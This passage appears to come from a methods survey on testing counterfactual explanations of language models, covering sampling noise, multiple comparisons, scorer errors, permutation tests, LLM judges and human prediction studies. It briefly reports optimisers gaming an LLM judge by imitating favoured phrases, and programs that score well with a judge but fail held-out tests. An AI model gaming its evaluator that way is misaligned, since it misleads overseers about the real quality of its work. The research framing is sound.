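The story study has such a control. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered the average negative sentiment of OLMo's stories from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the drop therefore came from paraphrasing itself, regardless of which sentences were chosen. The difference between the two conditions would probably be somewhat larger if the random selection had not included a sentence named in the explanation in about a third of cases.

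In the toxicity study, one unfinished sentence about a "band of merry Trump-" led Llama to write toxic text in 27 of 100 runs and OLMo in 3. Masking "band" or even "of" reduced Llama's count to 0. Goethals and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts around five words taken either from the explanations or from the most toxic prompts. OLMo's answers were toxic 3.0 percent of the time with words from the explanations and 2.3 percent with words from the most toxic prompts. If each figure averages 100 new prompts, as their description suggests, the difference is about a third of its standard error and could easily be chance.

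### How often an irrelevant word passes

Ten outputs are too few to rule out luck. Suppose 60 percent of a headline's articles are right-leaning and masking a certain word has no effect. The chance that fewer than 5 of 10 articles are right-leaning is

$$P(X \le 4) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.6^k \, 0.4^{10-k} \approx 0.166$$

If the headline has 12 words, none of them matters, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

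$$1 - (1 - 0.166)^{12} \approx 0.89$$

The published tables also list words that scored exactly 5 of 10, although the algorithm requires a score below the threshold. The last two columns show the effect of counting these words.

| True rate of the behaviour | One word passes | At least one of 12 passes | One word passes, counting 5 | At least one of 12 passes, counting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 89% | 37% | 99.6% |
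| 80% | 0.6% | 7% | 3% | 33% |

False explanations are much rarer when the behaviour is common, but nobody knows its true rate. A headline with a true rate of 60 percent scores 8 or more out of 10 in 17 percent of samples, so a study that selects high-scoring headlines will include many that scored high by chance. Searching for pairs adds more tests, since twelve words form 66 pairs. Even at a true rate of 80 percent, the chance that at least one irrelevant pair passes is 34 percent.

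More samples solve the problem, but it takes about 160 outputs per word to keep the chance of any false explanation among 12 words below 5 percent when the true rate is 60 percent. Karvonen and colleagues instead require a large effect. With 30 runs per prompt, the 50-point change that CHIVE requires is almost four times the largest possible standard error, so chance alone will rarely produce it.

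### When almost any word will do

Chance does not explain the most striking results in the case studies. When OLMo wrote ten articles for a 12-word headline about the death of a Boeing whistleblower, seven were right-leaning. Masking any one of the words "from", "is", "2nd", "to" or "die" reduced that number to 0. Even if the true rate of right-leaning articles were only 60 percent, masking a word that had no effect would produce 0 in ten only about once in 10,000 tests.

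A blank anywhere in the headline probably changes what this small model writes, since "from" and "is" are unlikely to each give the article its politics. OLMo averaged 4.77 explanations per headline, out of a maximum of five, and nearly all were single words. If masking almost any word removes the behaviour, the explanation should not single out one of them. The algorithm already scores every word in its second step, so publishing all the scores would show when this happens.

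To support an explanation, an edit must therefore change the outputs more than rerunning the original prompt would, and more than an irrelevant edit would.

### Comparing whole sets of outputs

Distribution-based perturbation analysis addresses the first test and needs no classifier. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar introduced it in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) and revised it in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025). The revised version works as follows.

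1. Run the original prompt $k$ times and the edited prompt $k$ times.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair of original outputs, usually as the cosine of their embeddings. These scores show how much the answers vary without any edit. Then calculate the similarity of every original output to every new one.
3. Measure how much the two sets of scores differ. The usual measure, $\omega$, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
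4. Mix all $2k$ outputs, split them at random into two groups of $k$, and calculate $\omega$ again. Repeat this $B$ times.

If the edit has no effect, the real split is just another random split. The p-value is therefore

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random splits with } \omega \text{ at least as large}}{1 + B}$$

With 999 random splits, of which 9 have an $\omega$ at least as large as the real one, $p$ is 0.01.

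The 2024 version shuffled the similarity scores instead of the outputs. With 20 outputs per prompt there are 590 scores, but they come from only 40 texts, and one unusual answer to the original prompt affects 39 of them. The scores are therefore correlated and shuffling them does not give a valid test, which is why Rauba and colleagues changed the procedure.

They recommend dividing the significance level by the number of tests when testing several edits. For 12 words, this lowers the level from 0.05 to about 0.004, and a p-value that small is possible only with at least 239 random splits.

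This test can detect a change that a fixed similarity threshold would miss. If the asthma edit consistently turns "safe" into "not safe", the cosine similarity between old and new answers may fall only slightly, but the fall can still be significant if it is larger than the usual variation. A consistent switch from "children" to "kids" can also be significant, so someone still has to read the answers to find out what changed.

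A non-significant result means that this similarity measure detected no shift with this many outputs, not that the edit had no effect. Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. With OpenAI's ada embeddings, the doctor instruction made no significant difference, but with three other embedding models the p-value was below 0.001. The same happened with the comedian instruction. The doctor instruction's effect also became significant when they kept the ada embeddings but replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the energy distance.

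Rauba and colleagues expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged, so they count the non-significant results as a success. The p-values don't show whether the other embedding models found a real change that ada missed or reacted to trivial differences in wording.

### Is the change larger than harmless rewording?

With enough runs, almost any edit produces a statistically significant difference in a model's answers. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician was great, writing his name as either "RA Fisher" or "R.A. Fisher". Over 168,700 runs of each question, the model answered "yes" 87.0 percent of the time without the dots and 94.8 percent with them. The difference is real, but few people would say the dots explain the model's opinion of Fisher.

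They therefore test whether an edit changes the answers more than harmless rewording does. The user defines a collection of questions that should count as equivalent, for example with "Prof." before the name or with "worked as a" instead of "was a". The procedure draws $m$ of these, runs each one $r$ times and records its share of "yes" answers, $\hat p_j$. It does the same for the edited question, whose share is $\hat p'$, and calculates

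$$T = \min_{j} \, |\hat p_j - \hat p'|$$

$T$ is the distance from the edited question to the closest harmless version. If $T$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the edit has had a larger effect than rewording usually has. This is a composite test because the hypothesis of no effect covers a range of "yes" rates.

In one run with a budget of 5 million answers, the procedure used 26 rewordings, about 192,000 runs of each, and a threshold of 0.085. The test rarely flagged the dots. It reliably detected the change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", but needed a larger budget to detect the change to "geneticist", which is closer in meaning to "statistician".

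The experiment took about 20 million prompts, 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and $200. That may be acceptable for one important edit but not for every candidate in a search. The test also handles only yes-or-no answers, and its error guarantee assumes that the "yes" rates of harmless rewordings are spread evenly over their range. Acharyya and colleagues found that the rates were not spread evenly in their own example.

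Another method, which takes less compute, compares the effects of edits and paraphrases over many prompts. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the figure was 14.1 percent. Each gender swap that changed the answer is a valid counterfactual, but it is poor evidence that the model relied on gender if rewording a sentence changes answers about as often.

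The paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit, because a large paraphrase would make a one-word edit seem to have no effect. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to one medical question 6 percent of the time when paraphrases changed 5 percent of the text, and 14 percent of the time when they changed 60 percent.

Controlling for sampling noise alone is not enough. In another set of medical questions, Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repeated runs of the original prompt did, but 12 of those effects were indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for some of the difference. With only 100 patients per test, the researchers could also have missed small effects. The method does detect strong effects. When the question was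 whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed the smaller Llama's answer 87 percent of the time.

### The scorer is part of what the explanation describes

Repeated sampling does nothing about a scorer that makes the same mistake every time. Let $t(x)$ be the share of outputs that really have the property of interest. Let $a$ be the share of these that the scorer recognises, and $b$ the share of the others that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

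$$s(x) = a\,t(x) + b\,\big(1 - t(x)\big)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for the original and the edited prompt, the measured change is

$$s(x) - s(x') = (a - b)\,\big[t(x) - t(x')\big]$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the measured change is 80 percent of the true change. Constant error rates therefore only make effects look smaller. The serious problem is an edit that changes the error rates, because the score can then change even if the property does not.

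One headline that Goethals and colleagues analysed reports that the Dow Jones index rose on hopes of an interest-rate cut. PoliticalBiasBERT labelled 8 of Llama's 10 articles right-leaning, and none when the word "cut" was masked. The articles may really have had a political slant that disappeared. Alternatively, the classifier may associate the vocabulary of financial news with the right, and the model may have written about something else once "cut" was gone. The explanation is correct for the model and classifier together in both cases, but it reveals something about the model's politics only in the first.

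Goethals and colleagues assume that the classifier is good enough for its purpose, which is a demanding assumption when the behaviour is rare. The classifier labelled 0.6 percent of OLMo's outputs as toxic, so if it wrongly flags one harmless text in 200, those errors could account for most of that rate.

### Why a long search finds the scorer's mistakes

A search makes errors in the scorer more harmful because it keeps looking until an edit gets a high score. Suppose the scorer recognises 90 percent of the edits that work and wrongly accepts 2 percent of those that don't. If only 1 percent of a generator's edits work, the proportion of accepted edits that really work is

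$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.31$$

So more than two thirds of the accepted explanations are false, even though the scorer is right 98 percent of the time. If 15 percent of the edits work, 89 percent of the accepted explanations are real. A better generator therefore makes the explanations more trustworthy with the same scorer, as well as saving calls to the explained model.

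Picking the highest score out of many makes the problem worse, because an edit can score highest because of a real effect, a lucky sample or an error in the scorer. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) describes a case from image classification, where a quick evaluation guides the choice of data transformations for training. In one setting, the quick scores were almost unrelated to the final results, and brute-force search found the highest scores but had the worst results after full training. Language models avoided this, possibly because they proposed between 10 and 270 candidates instead of thousands. They may also have proposed better candidates, and the paper notes that separating the two explanations would require comparing them with small random samples of the brute-force candidates.

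An optimiser can exploit a scorer's weaknesses without being told what they are. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a system that revised its own output raised its score from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by imitating phrases that the judging model scored highly, not by becoming more precise. Keeping the best-scoring edits favours the scorer's mistakes even when the generator never sees the scores. One such mistake occurred in CELL, where the NLI model misclassified a price as a contradiction of "Airline".

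Language models used as judges also do worse when choosing among many candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that they identified the correct record of a research task less often among four to seven flawed alternatives than in a single pair. Some of this drop is expected because each added alternative is another chance for error. A judge that is right in 90 percent of pairs, with independent errors, would prefer the correct record to all of five alternatives only 59 percent of the time.

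### When the scorer defines the question

Sometimes the scorer's mistakes belong in the explanation. Suppose a company runs a filter on its chatbot's answers, and a customer wants to know why the filter blocked a reply about children's medicine. If the filter blocks every answer that contains the word "overdose", an edit that leads the model to write "too much" instead is a correct explanation of the block, even though the original answer was harmless. The customer is asking about this filter's decision, so the filter can't be wrong about whether the answer was blocked.

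Goethals and colleagues allow any scorer for this reason, including a person or another company's system. Their explanations can also help developers find and fix a filter's errors. An explanation becomes false only when someone reports it as a fact about the model alone, for example by saying that the customer's question made the model give dangerous advice.

This reply doesn't remove sampling noise. A filter that blocks 60 percent of the answers to a question will still block fewer than 5 of 10 by chance as often as in the calculation above.

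### Retesting the chosen edit

The remedy is to treat the search's result as a hypothesis and test it once more on data the search did not use.

1. Choose one edit and stop searching.
2. Generate new outputs from both the original and the edited prompt. The original needs new outputs too, because the search may have started from it only because it scored unusually high.
3. Score them with a method that played no part in the search, such as a different classifier or people who don't know which prompt produced which output.
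4. Do the same for a few harmless edits of similar size.

The new outputs remove any advantage an edit got from a lucky sample, and the new scorer removes any advantage it got from the first scorer's errors. In the example where only 1 percent of edits work, a second scorer with the same error rates but independent mistakes would raise the share of real effects from 31 to 95 percent. The gain is smaller if the scorers share many mistakes, as two classifiers trained on the same data may. If a given filter defines the behaviour, the retest should keep that filter and change only the outputs.

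*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) uses the same separation to study programs written by a language model. The search uses a judge's ratings and one set of tests. A second set of tests, whose results are withheld from the search, determines whether a program is correct. A program that scores at least 0.8 in the search but fails the second set counts as gaming.

Retesting also takes fewer outputs than making the whole search reliable. For 12 words and a true rate of 60 percent, the search would need about 1,900 outputs to keep the risk of a false explanation below 5 percent. A smaller search followed by a retest needs about 185, with ten for each word and about 65 new ones for the chosen edit, plus the new outputs for the original prompt and the harmless edits. With 65 outputs, an irrelevant word passes the retest about 5 percent of the time. If the edit fails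 and the researcher moves on to the next candidate, that candidate needs its own new outputs and a stricter threshold, because testing candidates one after another is also a search.

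## Evaluating the finished explanation

An edit that survives a retest has changed the explained model's behaviour, but whether it makes a good explanation also depends on other properties. *Truth or Twist?* gives an example of how an edit can change behaviour and still be a poor explanation. Llama 3 70B was given a news report in which the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson strikes out 14 batters in 8 1/3 innings to help Arizona beat New York, and it edited the report to change the topic from sports to business. In the new version, Johnson strikes out 14 "deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters", his team ends a losing streak "in the stock market", and the National League becomes the "National Exchange".

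A version of DeepSeek-R1 showed uncertainty about this text before labelling it business. Suppose the model being explained is a classifier that changes its label in the same way.

| Question | Usual measure | The baseball edit |
|---|---|---|
| Did the explained model's answer change? | Running the explained model again | Yes |
| Was the edit small? | Edit distance | Fairly small: three words replaced and seven added in a text of 47 |
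| Is the text natural? | Perplexity or human ratings | No, since nobody strikes out deals |
| Did the correct label change? | Human annotators or a judge model | Doubtful, since the report still describes a baseball game |
| Can someone now predict the model better? | Accuracy on new inputs, with and without the explanation | Probably |

This edit would make poor training data, because its business label is probably wrong. It could still be a very good explanation, because it suggests that a few financial terms outweigh everything else in the text. Adding "in the stock market" to a football report and rerunning the classifier would test this.

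For naturalness, researchers often use perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for a small language model such as GPT-2 to predict:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the edited text. If GPT-2 gives every token a probability of 1/40, the perplexity is 40. A low perplexity means that the text is predictable, which is only roughly the same as being natural.

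Improving one measure can make another worse. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) lets the generator revise each failed edit several times, using feedback such as the classifier's confidence or a written critique. When Llama 3.3 70B edited news reports to change a BERT classifier's label, a single attempt with FIZLE succeeded 42 percent of the time, and revision with written critiques raised this to 90 percent. But the average cosine similarity to the original fell from 0.71 to 0.53, and the perplexity rose from 57 to 64. Part of the drop in similarity may be misleading, because an edit that changes almost nothing gets a high similarity score even if it fails.

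The same researchers had three people rate counterfactuals for ten news reports. The raters preferred the revised edits, and overall satisfaction improved the most. Three raters are too few for a firm conclusion. They also rated how well each counterfactual explains the model's decision, which nobody can tell from reading it.

### Who can judge the correct label

Anyone who uses edited texts as training data needs their correct labels, and researchers often let a language model supply them. *Truth or Twist?* tests which models are suited to this. Five generators, three from the Qwen 2.5 family and two from Llama 3, edited news reports, film reviews and sentence pairs with FIZLE and FLARE. Fifteen judge models then labelled the edited texts. Each judge had one of these relationships to the generator:

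- It was the same model.
- It was another model from the same family.
- It had the generator's size and architecture but had learned from the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.
- It came from another family and had additional training on the same dataset (BERT and RoBERTa).
- It came from another family and had no such training (Phi-4 and Mistral Large).

Ninety native English speakers labelled samples of 45 edited texts for each generator and dataset. The study compared the human flip rates with those of the judge models, measuring both against the original texts' correct labels. For each relationship between judge and generator, it divided the number of times a judge with that relationship came closest to the human flip rate by the number of times one was furthest from it. The ratio was 2.17 for judges from a different family than the generator that had not been trained on the dataset,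 0.83 for those that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.54 for BERT and RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa were generally the most accurate at labelling the original texts, so accuracy on ordinary texts is a poor guide to choosing a judge for edited ones.

Even the best judges differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average. *Truth or Twist?* concludes that a fully automated pipeline is not good enough and that people need to check the labels.

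However, the human labels may not be a reliable standard. For sentence pairs, annotators judged that the label had flipped in all the sampled texts, for every generator and both editing methods. On the same samples, the flip rates measured with judge models ranged from 42 to 91 percent. The paper suggests that inserted keywords swayed the annotators. If so, human errors account for part of the gap. For film reviews, the difference went the other way. When Llama 3 70B edited reviews with FIZLE, the flip rate was 42 percent by human labels and 86 percent by Llama's own labels.

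Comparing the flip rates of judges and people is also a rough test. Two judges can have the same flip rate but disagree about which texts flipped, and a human flip rate of 80 percent from 45 texts has a margin of error of about 12 points. The advice to choose an independent judge that was not trained on the dataset is based on only two models. One of them, Mistral Large, had the flip rates furthest from the human ones for all five generators when they edited sentence pairs with FLARE.

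Judges whose labels were close to people's did not always provide useful training labels. In another experiment, the researchers trained a new BERT classifier on 500 original texts and their edited versions. For news reports, labels from BERT or RoBERTa led to the highest accuracy on the original test set, whichever model generated the edits. This may be because the judge and the new classifier had similar architectures.

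These results concern the correct label. Whether an edit explains a prediction depends only on the label the explained model gives the edited text, whichever model wrote the edit. If Llama edits a text to explain its own label, Phi-4's label is irrelevant. The warning against using the generator as the judge therefore doesn't apply to this test, though it does apply to subjective judgments, such as whether the edited text sounds natural.

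### Predicting the answers to new questions

A valid counterfactual describes what the model did with two inputs, but people usually want to know what it will do with others. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's answers to related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to measure it for explanations in ordinary prose.

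In one example, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader will expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answers that it isn't. The explanation is factually reasonable but misleads the reader about how the model behaves.

Let $h_e(x')$ be the answer that a reader of explanation $e$ expects for a new question $x'$, and let $f(x')$ be the model's real answer. Let $C^*$ be the set of new questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Precision is the share of these expectations that turn out to be right:

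$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h_e(x') = f(x')\big]$$

Generality measures how varied the questions are:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over pairs in } C^*$$

where $\alpha$ is a similarity measure such as Jaccard. An explanation that people don't eat meat would be more general than one that Muslims don't eat pork, because it implies answers to a wider range of questions.

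To find test questions, Chen and colleagues gave each explanation to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and prompted them for related questions whose answers it would probably imply. Human annotators then decided what answer, if any, followed from the explanation, and could use common sense to fill in what it left out. For example, if an explanation claimed that omnivores can use chopsticks, they could infer that the model would say pigs can. The explanations implied no answer to about 41 percent of the generated general-knowledge questions. Precision ignores these questions, so a vague explanation can score well as long as the few answers it implies are right.

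Precision was 77 to 84 percent for general-knowledge questions and 85 to 93 percent for a second task, in which the model picked the better of two replies and GPT-4 replaced the annotators. An explanation's precision barely correlated with how plausible people found it (0.01 to 0.02), which is another reason to distrust satisfaction ratings.

It is hard to say whether 80 percent is good, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, and someone with general knowledge who has seen the model's first answer should do better than that. As a check on the method, Chen and colleagues made the models justify the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83 to 38 percent. Precision can evidently be used to detect a very bad explanation. But simply stating the rejected answer might have misled readers nearly as much, so the check does not show how much the explanation itself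 contributed.

The same kind of test would work for a counterfactual explanation. Suppose someone learns that "with asthma" changes the model's answer about the children's drug to "not safe". Asking them to predict the model's answer for adults with asthma, or children with diabetes, would test whether they have learned something about the model, while asking about children with asthma would only test their memory.

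### Prediction without the explanation

The missing control is to have people also predict the model's answers without the explanation, and to measure how much the explanation improves their predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did this with 28 student volunteers. The participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

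There were seven follow-ups for each of 50 questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each wrote one freely. The other four each made a particular type of change:

- GPT-4 added an "if" clause meant to reverse the answer. One question asks whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins if they had the right size, shape and weight.
- Another type added one or two relevant facts.
- A third replaced a key term with a synonym or a broader term.
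- The last replaced a word such as "some" with a stronger or weaker one, such as "most".

The table gives the edit distance as a fraction of the text's length, the share of follow-ups that changed the explained model's answer, and the share of people's predictions that were correct.

| Follow-up question | Edit distance | Answer changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
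| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.71 | 53% | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.63 | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| "If" clause | 1.48 | 53% | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 1.26 | 35% | 76% | 82% |
| Synonym or broader term | 0.20 | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| Stronger or weaker word | 0.18 | 40% | 82% | 84% |

After participants saw the explanations, their average confidence rose sharply, from 3.21 to 4.38, but their overall accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Some of the added confidence may come from seeing the questions a second time. The accuracy gain is about 14 predictions out of 700, which could be chance unless participants rarely changed their minds. This is weak evidence for Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people predict the model.

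Flip rate and edit distance (which the paper calls textual similarity) describe a pair of questions but don't account for the reader. Explanations helped people most with questions made by adding facts, even though this method scores among the worst on these two measures because it makes a large edit that seldom changes the answer. The differences in how much explanations helped are small enough to be noise, but people's accuracy also varies in ways that the two measures don't predict. For example, questions with an "if" clause and questions written by GPT-4 changed the answer equally often, but without an explanation people were right on about 36 percent of the first and 46 percent of the second.

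Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors, and the gains were far larger. Accuracy rose by 30 to 32 points on average for GPT-3.5 and by 15 to 16 points for GPT-4.1. But unlike the participants, these models could decline to guess, and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. On the questions with a stronger or weaker word, with GPT-4's chain of thought as the explanation, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 33 to 56 percent, mainly because it answered 66 percent of them instead of 39. When it did guess, it was right 84 percent of the time without the explanation and 85 percent with it. With coin flips for the unanswered questions, the gain would have been about 10 points instead of 23.

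Language models are doubtful substitutes for human readers in this test. On the questions that both answered, GPT-3.5 agreed with people about 60 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 about 57 percent, where chance agreement would be 50 percent. Chen and colleagues found much better agreement on general-knowledge questions, with GPT-4 matching annotators about as well as the annotators matched each other. Their annotators had passed an exam and were judging what a text implies, which leaves less room for disagreement than guessing what a model will say.

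### The model that writes the test questions

In the human study, the type of question changed people's accuracy by up to 46 points, while the explanation changed it by at most 6, so whoever writes the questions strongly influences the result. Hong and Roth prompted the three language models to write follow-up questions whose answers the models could confidently guess. A writer that follows this instruction will avoid questions that the explained model might answer unexpectedly, which are the most likely to expose a misleading explanation.

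The published results also allow a check on whether a model's explanations score higher on test questions the model wrote itself. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 correctly predicted the explained model's answer after reading that model's chain of thought, with refusals counted as errors.

| Explained model | Questions by GPT-3.5 | Questions by GPT-4 | Questions by Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 65% | 64% |
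| GPT-4 | 69% | 81% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 | 71% | 82% | 80% |

GPT-4's questions were the easiest for all three explained models, mainly because GPT-4.1 guessed more often on them. There is no sign that models have an advantage on their own questions. After the same correction for skill and difficulty as for self-generated edits, the advantage for GPT-4 and Llama averages only a quarter of a point. People, however, found GPT-4's questions the hardest of the three sets and predicted GPT-4's answers no better than chance.

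The mix of questions affects the measured precision even if each question is fair. Suppose a model explains that the drug is unsafe for anyone with a lung disease. It follows this rule in 95 percent of questions about asthma but in only 40 percent of questions about rarer lung diseases. If nine out of ten generated questions are about asthma, the measured precision will be about 90 percent. If the questions are split equally between asthma and the rarer diseases, it will be about 68 percent. Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of users. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that a model's users and developers decide which inputs they care about.

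*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids having to choose a generator by taking most of its test cases from real records, such as those of patients or employees. It argues that changing one concept at a time misses how concepts interact, and that language models that edit freely can describe patients who make no medical sense. A question too far from the original can also test the wrong thing. For example, a model might answer that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea and explain that it compared their weights. Predicting its answer about a pea and a dollar bill requires its estimate of the bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't mention.

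In one case from the same study, a failure depended on a single edit. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved and killed the men. Test cases that changed only the number of people would not have exposed the contradiction. Across the models whose rates the study lists, all five predictors were wrong in 6 to 15 percent of cases after reading the explanation.

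Real records exist mainly for tabular data, so someone still has to write the test questions for open-ended prompts. Using several generators and reporting the results for each would at least show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of generator.

### Help that any explanation would give

An explanation can improve predictions even if it contains little information about the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth used 1,204 human-written pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini predicted a model's answer to the second question, with or without the model's explanation of its answer to the first. Llama 3 8B's chain of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 points, while an explanation that Llama wrote after answering raised it by 3.2 points.

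But Llama's chain of thought also helped GPT-5-mini predict the answers of Qwen and Mistral, by 18.2 points on average, so most of the benefit probably came from information about the passage. In one case, the reasoning included a detail that any careful reader could have supplied, that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would find no answer to a question about the Eastern office.

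A good evaluation therefore needs another model's explanation as a second control, as in the swaps between model families. The comparison shows how much of the help is specific to the explained model.

Randomness in the explained model limits how much any explanation can help predict its answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates this limit by running two models repeatedly and calculating how well a predictor would do if it always chose the most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor would achieve 77.8 percent of the possible improvement, while the model's own explanations achieved 35.6 percent. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 percent. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall in both models.

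The result also depends on how good the predictor already is. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour, using the explanations from CHIVE's investigations as examples. They gave the new explanations to other models, which had to predict the effects of prompt edits. Weaker predictors did better with the explanations than without them, but stronger predictors did worse because the explanations' confident, specific claims about edits were often wrong.
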